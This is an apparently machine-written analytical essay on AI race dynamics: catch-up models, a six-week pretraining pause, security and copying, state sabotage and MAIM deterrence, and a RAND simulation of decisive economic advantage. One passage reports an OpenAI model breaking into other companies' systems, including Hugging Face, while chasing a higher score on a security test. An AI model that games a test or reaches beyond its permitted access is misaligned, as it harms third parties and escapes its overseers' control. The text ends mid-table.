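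Easy copying keeps the race close but makes getting ahead less worthwhile. A follower that copies its way from two steps behind to one raises its spending from 0.07 to 4.7. But copying reduces spending earlier in the race, when both developers need two steps. Each spends 16.4 to get ahead if copying is impossible, 8.2 if the loser can immediately copy the winner's step half the time, and nothing until the last step if the loser can always copy. By contrast, Kassab and Xie's players invested more after a round in which knowledge had spilled over between them.

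Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) studied whether the gap between two companies tends to grow or shrink in a contest with no finish line. One strong influence in their model is the companies' combined profit, and the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises it. Suppose each company earns 3 a year when they are level, but the leader earns 8 and the follower 1 when they are apart. The leader would lose 5 if the gap closed and the follower would gain only 2, so the leader fights harder to keep it open. If instead each earned 5 when level, and the leader earned 7 and the follower 1 when apart, the follower would gain 4 by catching up and the leader would lose only 2, so the gap would tend to close.

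Aghion and colleagues found a similar split in 2005. In their model, stronger competition makes neck-and-neck companies innovate more, because each wants to escape a rival that holds down its profits. It discourages companies that are behind, because catching up would only bring them into that competition. In industry data, they also found that the average gap between leaders and followers was larger where competition was stronger. Strong competition between AI developers may therefore not keep them close together.

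### Who gives up in the AI race?

Few AI developers seem to have given up. Mistral and Meta kept releasing models while well behind, and developers tended to improve most in the categories where they trailed, although this may be mostly regression to the mean. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, a follower drops out when the prize is too small for two. That condition doesn't fit a market in which several companies sell AI at once, but it might fit later if the first developer to automate its research could take most of the market.

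Investors can strengthen a leader by funding more chips, and researchers can strengthen it by choosing to work there. But investors have also backed many new laboratories, which makes sense if they are betting that one will leap past the leader. Researchers also care about more than who is ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became much more interested in the practice after candidates told them this. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top".

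Amodei concedes that this works better for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals both to adopt better practices and to race to superintelligence. When a lead makes rivals race harder, that is the opposite of the discouragement effect. A likely reason is that everyone else learns from a leader's success how much the technology is worth, whereas in the simple race models they already know.

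States may be even harder to discourage, because a government that fears for its security will pay far more to win than a company could earn. Suppose winning the race in the example is worth 100 to the leader but 400 to a state-backed follower. When the follower is one step behind, it spends 51 instead of 4.7, while the leader spends 19. The follower wins the next round 73% of the time. Huang's warning that export controls would spur Chinese chipmaking relies on a similar response. A government that sees a widening gap as a threat can also respond with sabotage.

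### Spending a lead on safety

A leader can use its lead to slow down and make its AI safer, but its rivals may respond. In the example, if a leader one step ahead lets the follower draw level, the leader's chance of winning falls from 87.5% to 50% and the follower's spending rises fivefold. A leader two steps ahead could give up one step and still win 87.5% of the time. The same pause reduces a developer's chance of winning much less when it has a comfortable lead, which the leading American companies don't have over each other.

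In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to raise its score on a computer security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. In the prisoner's dilemma the title refers to, both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does.

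Later that month, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about this problem. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text, which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It doesn't ask anybody to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. By one count, made while signatures were still being collected, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore better evidence of worry among prominent researchers than of what most employees think.

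A company could also pause alone to see whether others follow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that the company move its researchers to safety and products during the pause instead of firing them, and resume training if others don't follow. This would limit how much of its lead it could lose. Irving thinks such a pause is in one way easier than promising to pause if others do, because to keep that promise the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

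In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve AI more slowly. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The company delayed pretraining mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model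 pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the announcement covered much more than the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay slowed Anthropic very little.

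### How six weeks become three days

The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland says the effect is small because research and development don't stop, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

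Anthropic can keep looking for better algorithms during the six weeks, using its existing models and chips. It can also keep improving those models with reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). When pretraining begins, it can use anything researchers have discovered in the meantime, so the delayed model may be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November.

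What Anthropic loses is mostly the help the new model would have given its researchers if it had arrived on time. Suppose they work 6% more slowly for the 42 days they have to wait for it. They lose

42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

of work. If they stopped all research for six weeks, they would lose the whole 42 days. Part of the lost time can also shrink later. If more chips have made research four times as fast by the time dangerous capabilities are close, ten days of work lost now would delay them by only two and a half. Lifland doesn't say how much each of these effects contributes.

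The estimate would be too low if pretraining mattered more than it does in the model, for example because reinforcement learning on the old models soon stopped helping. It also covers only the pretraining delay, and moving more than 100 people to other work could slow Anthropic further.

A short delay to every new model slows progress more than a longer delay to one. Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait slows every round of self-improvement, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model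 and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait delays it by only about four months, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

If a rival doesn't slow down, Anthropic's lead over it shrinks by about as much as Anthropic's own progress is delayed. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, the six-week delay therefore shortens the lead by about three days, or between 1% and 2% of the six and a half months by which American models recently led Chinese ones. A complete six-week stop would shorten that lead by about a fifth. The commercial setback may be longer than three days, since customers could wait up to six weeks longer for the next generation of Claude.

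The delay's weakness is that it sets Anthropic back only three days, so the world gains only three days to prepare for dangerous AI. Anthropic does get six more weeks to secure its systems before the new model exists. But if its older models can reach dangerous capabilities with further training, it has to secure those models just as urgently. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discuss the same weakness in an OpenAI proposal to limit how good pretrained models can get, which doesn't cover advances made outside pretraining.

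Gaining much more time requires cutting the research itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe an example company that uses 64% of its computing power for research on more capable AI. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They also want independent auditors to check how companies use their chips, so that rivals can trust a company that says it is slowing down.

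A year is nearly twice the recent American lead over China. If Chinese developers carried on at full speed, the United States could lose first place well before the year was over. They might slow down, though, because they learn so much from American models. In the earlier catch-up equation, a follower that only copies, with a copying time of six months, would still have 14% of the original gap left after a year and would never overtake a leader that stopped. A follower with strong research of its own could pass the leader long before the year ended.

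Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether the American lead gives developers enough time to make AI safe. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he opposes a complete pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

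## Leads that protect themselves: security, sabotage and capture of resources

A leader that gets far enough ahead may be able to stop its followers from catching up. Its AI could guard its secrets better than people do, disrupt a rival's research, or earn enough money to buy the chips the rival needs. The basic catch-up equation can't describe these effects because, in it, a follower copies at the same rate however far behind it is.

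### A copying rate that falls as the gap grows

A small change to the equation makes the copying rate depend on the gap:

G′ = g − s − c(G) × G

As before, G is the capability gap on a logarithmic scale, g is the leader's growth rate, and s is the rate at which the follower would grow from its own research. Better security lowers c, sabotaging the follower lowers s, and buying up scarce inputs raises g. A lead protects itself if a larger G makes any of these actions easier.

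Take security first, and suppose that

c(G) = c₀ / (1 + (G/k)²)

where c₀ is the copying rate between developers that are level, and k is the gap at which this rate has halved. Let copying take six months when the developers are close, and let k be 2.5 doublings, which makes the leader 5.7 times as capable as the follower. The total amount the follower copies each month rises at first, because a wider gap leaves more to copy. It peaks when the gap reaches k and then falls, because the leader's secrets are getting harder to obtain.

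The gap therefore has a tipping point. The first column of the table shows how many doublings the leader would gain on the follower every six months if nobody copied anything.

| Doublings gained in six months without copying | Ratio at which the gap settles | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 32 |
| 1.2 | 3.7 | 10 |
| More than 1.25 | never settles | none |

If the leader doubles its capability every six months, copying brings the ratio of its capability to the follower's back to 2.4 from anywhere below 32. Above 32, the follower copies so little that the gap keeps growing, even though the leader's pace hasn't changed. If the leader gains more than 1.25 doublings every six months, the follower can't keep up from any starting point. Under the basic equation, the ratio still settled at 16 when the leader gained four doublings every six months.

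A temporary acceleration can therefore have a permanent effect. Suppose the ratio between leader and follower has settled at 2.4, and the leader's gain then rises from one doubling every six months to four doublings. After about eight months the ratio passes 32, and the follower can't recover even if the leader then returns to its old pace. If the gain rises to ten doublings every six months, the ratio reaches 32 in two and a half months.

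The formula allows copying to slow almost to a stop, which is doubtful. If papers and products always revealed enough to keep the copying rate at a tenth of its original level, a leader gaining one doubling every six months would end up about 1,000 times as capable as the follower and then pull no further ahead. For a follower with no research of its own, that is a lag of five years. Nobody has measured k either. If copying took twice as long only at a gap of five doublings, the leader would need to gain 2.5 doublings every six months to keep pulling ahead. Whether a lead keeps growing therefore depends heavily on how much harder AI makes it to copy a leader that is well ahead.

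### Will the secrets stop leaking?

Kokotajlo assumed in 2019 that leaks would hardly speed up. In support, he pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build its first bomb. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought a single AI project could do better than Britain because a whole economy has far more places to leak from.

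In his later exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo went further and argued that leaks would become rarer. He reasoned that once AIs do the research, few people would need to know the important secrets, so rivals would have few people to bribe or hire away, and a human spy couldn't join a staff of AIs. He also expected it to be easier to stop AIs from leaking than a whole industry of people, and he was fairly confident that a leader deep into an intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack.

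Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he thought they accounted for only a small part of the technology that spreads, and that selling and publicizing products mattered more. If a leader sells access to its AI, rivals can use the outputs to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Forethought adds that a country can't realistically prevent others from obtaining a single chip, phone or robot, which they can then take apart. If foreign factories build the new robots, as Davidson expects, many of the robots will be outside the leader's borders from the start.

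A leader could operate for a while without selling anything. In 2019, Kokotajlo gave the example of DeepMind, which had never made a profit and relied on its parent company for money. He thought a project could survive for about five years on funding from investors, a parent company or a government. This was more plausible when the best AI cost far less to train. A government could still cover the cost, and it would also have the strongest reasons for secrecy.

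Taking products apart may not help a follower much if its AI is too weak. Davidson first assumed that AI would speed up copying as much as invention, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo replied that this holds only if both sides have similar AI, because a follower that relied on people would still copy at human speed. Davidson then estimated that, in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He accepted that copying could be too slow in that case, at least until the leader's software stopped improving. So how fast c falls depends partly on how fast the leader is progressing, and a rapid acceleration could widen the gap and make copying harder.

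### What the models of 2026 imply

Kokotajlo's argument about staff doesn't apply yet, because many people at the leading developers still know how their models work. His argument about hacking is easier to check, though the evidence so far is mostly about attack.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar model. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run. AISI had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the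 UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience.

These results make it more plausible that a follower with good AI could steal a leader's weights, and that a leader could break into a follower's systems. But AISI turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The tests show how quickly AI has improved at attacking, but they provide little evidence about how well a network defended by equally good AI would resist.

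AI does help defenders. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to check its own cloud systems for setup mistakes, and it found and fixed several real problems. A leader can do the same with models its followers don't have, and this helps more the weaker the followers' AI is. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of security tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from the eight months AISI had estimated three months earlier. With a four-month lead, the leader's AI could handle tasks 1.4 times as long as the follower's at the slower pace and 1.8 times as long at the faster one.

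That is a modest advantage, and Anthropic's rivals soon caught up with its models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that an OpenAI model became the second to complete AISI's simulation. Moonshot took about four months to match Mythos 5. Defenders with early access had a few months at most to fix their software. This looks like the left side of the model's curve, where the leader's AI isn't yet good enough to slow copying much.

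Security can also slow the leader down. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its protection of model weights and restricted network access around its most capable models. In August it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it hardened its research systems. This delay is worthwhile if the measures prevent even one theft, because stealing the latest weights closes most of the software gap, however large. Even a leader beyond the tipping point is therefore vulnerable to a single security failure. Aschenbrenner warned in *Situational Awareness* that a thief with a stolen AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion and, if it took fewer precautions, finish first.

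### Sabotage by the leader

Sabotage can widen a lead without any progress by the leader. Suppose the leader grows by three doublings every six months and the follower's own research gives it two, so that the ratio between them settles at 2.4. If sabotage halves the follower's research, the ratio passes 32 after a little over two years. After that, the follower could not close the gap even if the sabotage stopped.

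Forethought mentions cyberattacks on rivals as one way a company could make a temporary lead last. Amadori and colleagues describe the dominance doctrine, according to which a state with a decisive strategic advantage could stop every other AI program by threats or by force. Followers, who normally retrace the leader's path, could then go no further.

Sabotage would help a leading state most while its lead is still small, but the follower could then retaliate with AI almost as good as the leader's. Once the leader has a decisive advantage, it can act safely but has the least need for sabotage. Between companies in one country, sabotage would also be a crime, and the victim could go to the police and the courts.

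### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The follower may also want to strike before the leader gets out of reach. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, built a theory of deterrence on this incentive. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

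*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to defeat all its rivals, even ones with nuclear weapons. The rivals couldn't trust it to hold back, so they would rather sabotage its AI project than wait. They could do this because advanced AI needs chips from fragile supply chains and enormous data centers that are hard to hide or bury, and because AI companies have lax security. They could begin by secretly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers as a last resort. If each state expects this, each has little to gain from a bid for dominance and a reason to accept limits and inspections.

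The paper's main example of a project worth stopping is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research entirely on their own. According to a comment defending the proposal, posted under an essay by two of its critics, the gap between states matters more than how capable any one state's AI is. If every state were confident that the gap would stay small, none would have much reason to attack, but a recursion can turn a lead of a few months into a huge difference in capability. The comment also counts stealing weights as sabotage, since it shrinks the gap.

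**Detection.** To act against a rival in time, a state has to know what the rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and data centers isn't enough, because a better algorithm can matter as much and satellites can't detect it. DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025. A state might miss a real breakthrough, or it might see its rival buying chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack for no reason. Spies who monitor a rival's project can also steal from it, which makes the rival less willing to tolerate them.

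The time available might also be short. In the copying model, a follower whose rival suddenly starts gaining four doublings every six months has about eight months to stop the acceleration before the gap becomes permanent, or two and a half months if the rival gains ten. One critic thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and they also propose inspections and earlier red lines. The general requirement, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, is that there be some level of AI progress that states can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

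Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a missile launch is an obvious line to draw, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with vague lines. The United States has never specified how severe a cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down its power grid. That is a fair reply, but everybody already agrees not to attack power grids, whereas building better AI is normal business.

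Wildeford and Delaney worry that AI could disguise the source of an attack by imitating another country's methods, so that the victim wouldn't know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat to an AI project doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because a government deciding whether to start a risky project has to consider that somebody may wreck it. They seem right, but attribution still matters for limiting sabotage. As *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out, an aggressor is deterred only if it thinks it might get caught. A state that could sabotage in secret might do so long before its rival was a serious threat, and the victim might retaliate against the wrong country.

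A state that attacks an AI project risks retaliation, so its threat to attack might not be credible. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear response. AI Frontiers describes the opposite danger, that each side expects the other to attack first and so tries to strike before it does. Hendrycks and Khoja accept many of these dangers but argue that they come from racing to superintelligence at all, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce them.

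Better security makes this problem worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that AI projects would need enough security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing their models, but little enough for rival states to see their progress and sabotage it. That is a narrow range. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), only the threat of missile strikes would be left if projects became nearly impossible to hack. The defenses that Kokotajlo argues would keep a leader's secrets safe would therefore also remove the milder ways of stopping that leader. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation. But OpenAI and others are hardening theirs for good reasons unrelated to deterrence, including the threats from thieves and from the developers' own models.

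Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised an objection that may be harder to answer: a country loses its project whether it gives it up or its rivals wreck it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that repeated sabotage, and guarding against it, would take resources away from research and slow the project. That falls short of preventing superintelligence, but a follower may only need to slow the leader enough to catch up.

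Two proposals aim to make a lead matter less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever an adversary's advanced AI can do. A follower that expects to survive being behind has less reason to strike first. But resilience takes time to build, so states would benefit most by starting well before anyone is close to a recursion.

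### Buying up chips, companies and factories

A leader can also protect its position by buying what its followers need. Davidson suggests that the leading company might acquire most of the world's AI chips, either because its better demonstrations attract more investment or because its better algorithms let it earn more from each chip and so pay more for chips.

Suppose two developers have 100,000 chips each, but the leader's software is twice as efficient, giving it twice the follower's effective compute. If the leader outbids the follower for half of the follower's chips, it will have 150,000 chips to the follower's 50,000, and its advantage in effective compute will rise from twofold to sixfold. Even if the follower later copies the software, the leader will still have three times as many chips, so buying chips can preserve a lead after the software advantage is gone.

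Electricity contracts work the same way when power is scarce, because a company that contracts for most of a region's spare power leaves little for competitors who want to build there. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* notes that a known leader also attracts talent more easily. That advantage would shrink once AI did most of the research.

Buying inputs seems more useful against competitors at home than against another country. An American leader can outbid American rivals for Nvidia's chips, but the Chinese government can reserve Huawei's chips for Chinese companies. Chipmakers also have a reason to keep several large customers, because a single buyer could push prices down. The leader also has to earn the money for these purchases, and if it does so by selling access to its best AI, it makes distillation easier, so g and c rise together.

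Davidson also considers whether one company could come to own more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. He puts the world's productive stock at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy outright. But a company that acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled that every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. It would have to do this before a rival's AI caught up. If its capital doubled only once a year, his estimate for the period just after AI reached human level, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He called the plan plausible but unlikely, and later thought it somewhat more plausible because the AI at the end of a software explosion would be far better than human-level.

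Some companies may refuse to sell to the leader. ASML, for example, could wait for a second AI developer. Kokotajlo thought a leader with superintelligence could get around this by taking over ASML, stealing its data, hiring its staff, or paying its suppliers to help build competing machines within six months. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because ASML keeps important data on computers with no internet connection and much of its knowledge is in people's heads. He also thought going to the suppliers would take the leader many months, since ASML built its factories from many years of their output. The disagreement depends on whether these obstacles would delay the leader for longer than its lead. Governments could also step in, since a company with that much industry would be a military threat to them.

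### Claiming the resources of space

Davidson argues that a country with a temporary lead in technology could become permanently dominant by claiming the solar system's raw materials and most of the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

Davidson's main doubt, which he leaves unresolved, is whether a country could take a much larger share of the solar system than it already has on Earth. A country with 60% of the world's output might be able to claim only about 60% of the solar system, especially if the others saw what was happening and hurried to claim their own share. To get over 90%, it would need some advantage that grows during the scramble, such as being first. Davidson also thinks it might persuade others to let it go ahead by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

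The value of being first depends on how fast the machines that claim resources can multiply. Suppose a country with 60% of output starts with 1.5 times as many machines as everyone else combined, both fleets double at the same rate, and each keeps whatever it claims. To end up with 90%, the country needs nine times as many machines as the others, which is six times its original advantage and requires a head start of about 2.6 doublings. That takes less than three months if the machines double every month, and about two years and seven months if they double every year. A three-month lead could therefore give the country more than 90% of the solar system if the machines double monthly, but little more than its original 60% if they double yearly.

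Even dividing resources in proportion to economic output could make a lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output during a period of very fast growth. When technology stops improving, others catch up and the country's share of output falls. But if it claims 90% of the solar system's energy before then, it keeps nine times as much energy as everyone else combined, even after their technology is equally good.

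Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this. Launching enough machinery to claim most of the solar system would be very hard to hide, so they would probably see it coming. Whether they could stop it would depend on how far their weapons had fallen behind by then.

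## A formal model that combines the forces: RAND's two-bloc simulation

Self-improvement, copying, scarce hardware and reinvestment all affect a lead at the same time, and each can strengthen or cancel the others. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, combines them in a model of two economies that compete once AI can do any work people can.

A country has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance in time to matter. The advantage is in income and productivity, so a country can have it without being able or willing to dominate anyone by force. A lead of any size may qualify, but only if it keeps growing. The idea builds on Davidson's argument, written for Forethought, that the country ahead in AI might outgrow the rest of the world.

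### Three gaps

The model tracks how far ahead the leader is in three things: the quality of its technology (Δx), how much AI labor its economy uses (Δz), and its hardware (Δh). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. A gap of 0 means they are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change each year at the rates

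Δx′ = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

Δz′ = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δh′ = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

where Δy is the income gap. The symbols φ, ξ and ψ stand for a temporary head start, which fades after a set number of months. The three λs describe how each gap affects its own growth. A negative λ means the follower catches up, and a positive one means the gap feeds itself.

The other terms connect the gaps. Using AI widely produces experience and data that improve the technology (β), and better technology is worth using more widely (ρ). A richer country can build more hardware (μ). If the leader's deployment gets too far ahead of its hardware, the shortage holds deployment back (τ). A country learns only from AI it runs, so the first equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps.

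| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Effect of deployment on technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Effect of technology on deployment | 0 to 1 |
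| τ | Strength of the hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | Effect of income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

Sytsma based the range for λz on the spread of smartphones and the range for λh on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centers. The range for μ corresponds to spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. There is no comparable evidence for β and ρ, so Sytsma let them vary from no effect to a very strong one.

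Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, the income gap is Δx + Δz. If they respond slowly, only 70% of that gap appears at first. A leader whose productivity doubles relative to the follower's is then about 1.6 times as rich at first, and twice as rich once capital has adjusted. Slow investment delays part of the income gap but doesn't stop the other gaps from growing.

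### When a lead feeds itself

Once the head start has faded, the lead either shrinks or grows by itself. It always grows if λx is above 0, which is how the model represents recursive self-improvement. With λx at 0.25, the technology gap doubles every 2.8 years even if deployment adds nothing. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs' technology levels, so each doubling squares that ratio. A leader that is twice as good as its rival becomes 4 times as good, then 16 times, then 256 times.

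A lead can also grow when λx is negative and knowledge spreads to the follower. This happens through the deployment flywheel, in which wider use improves the technology and better technology leads to wider use. If hardware is plentiful, the equations reduce to

Δx′ = λx·Δx + β·Δz

Δz′ = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

Imagine holding the technology gap at 1. The deployment gap settles where the push from better technology, ρ, balances the follower's catching up, so it settles at ρ/|λz|. Learning from that much extra deployment widens the technology gap by βρ/|λz| a year, while copying narrows it by |λx|. Learning wins if

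βρ > λx·λz

The right-hand side is positive because both λs are negative.

Suppose λx and λz are −0.2, so that either gap alone would halve every three and a half years, and β and ρ are 0.9. Then βρ is 0.81, while λx·λz is only 0.04. When the leader is equally far ahead in technology and deployment, each gap grows at −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 times its own size per year, so it doubles about once a year even though knowledge keeps diffusing. A leader that starts 10% ahead in both is 1.2 times as rich as the follower. If capital adjusts quickly, the leader is 1.5 times as rich after a year, 4.7 times after three years and more than 500 times after five.

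That assumes the leader never runs short of hardware, and in this example it would. Even with μ at its maximum of 0.1 and λh at −0.2, the hardware gap would grow to only about a fifth of the deployment gap. The shortage then limits what the leader can run, and hardware takes the place of deployment in the loop:

Δx′ = λx·Δx + β·Δh

Δh′ = μ·Δx + (λh + μ)·Δh

The lead can still grow, because a richer leader builds more hardware, runs more AI, learns more from it and gets richer again. This is the hardware-reinvestment loop. With λx and λh + μ both negative, it widens the gap if

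βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

The loop is much slower than the flywheel. In the same example, the gaps grow at a rate of 0.15 a year instead of 0.7, so they double every four and a half years.

Reinvestment can also decide whether the gap grows or shrinks. One of Sytsma's illustrative cases has all three λs at −0.15, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. With plenty of hardware, the flywheel would make the gap grow. With a shortage, βμ is 0.010 and the right-hand side is 0.015, so the gap shrinks, taking 32 years to halve. If the leader's income had twice the effect on its hardware, the gap would double every 14 years. A follower watching for a few years could hardly tell these cases apart.

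### What the simulation found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, 500 times for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of capital adjustment. Each run covered 20 years. For each one, Sytsma drew the parameters at random from the ranges in the table, with every value in a range equally likely.

| Head start | Lead shrinks, fast / slow capital | Hundredfold income gap, fast / slow capital |
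|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but hadn't reached a hundredfold income gap by year 20. By then, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because the lead was still growing, but most people wouldn't consider a 30% gap after two decades decisive.

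A hundredfold gap appeared in 2,024 runs, and λx was above 0 in 1,942 (96%) of them. Of the other 82, the hardware-reinvestment loop produced 80 and the pure deployment flywheel produced two. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter article with the same title as the report, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

The flywheel condition βρ > λx·λz is easy to satisfy in these ranges. About 86% of the draws with a negative λx satisfy it, though Sytsma attributes the flywheel's rarity partly to the narrow conditions it needs. Few flywheels keep enough hardware, because μ never exceeds 0.1, so most turn into the slower hardware loop.

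A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but barely changed how many leads shrank. Apart from the switch between plentiful and scarce hardware, every term in the equations is proportional to a gap, so whether a lead grows doesn't depend on its size. Sytsma's simulation therefore can't test whether a longer head start could push a lead past a tipping point, as a temporary acceleration did in the earlier copying model.

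In every run, the same bloc also starts ahead in technology, deployment and hardware, so the simulation doesn't test the shorter article's suggestion that China could gain an advantage through deployment and infrastructure without leading at the frontier. The equations do allow one country to start ahead in technology and the other in deployment. In the flywheel example with plentiful hardware, if one country's technology is twice as good but its rival uses three times as much AI labor, the rival overtakes it in technology within ten months.

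It is not known whether real flywheels are that strong. Raman and colleagues found that usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, has become more spread out among developers, whereas a strong flywheel would tend to concentrate it on the leader. But OpenRouter handles a small part of the market, and its customers can switch models far more easily than most companies can.

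### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma went back to the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower act once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its access to hardware. In "ecosystem containment", it limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

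| Policy | λx above 0 | λx below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
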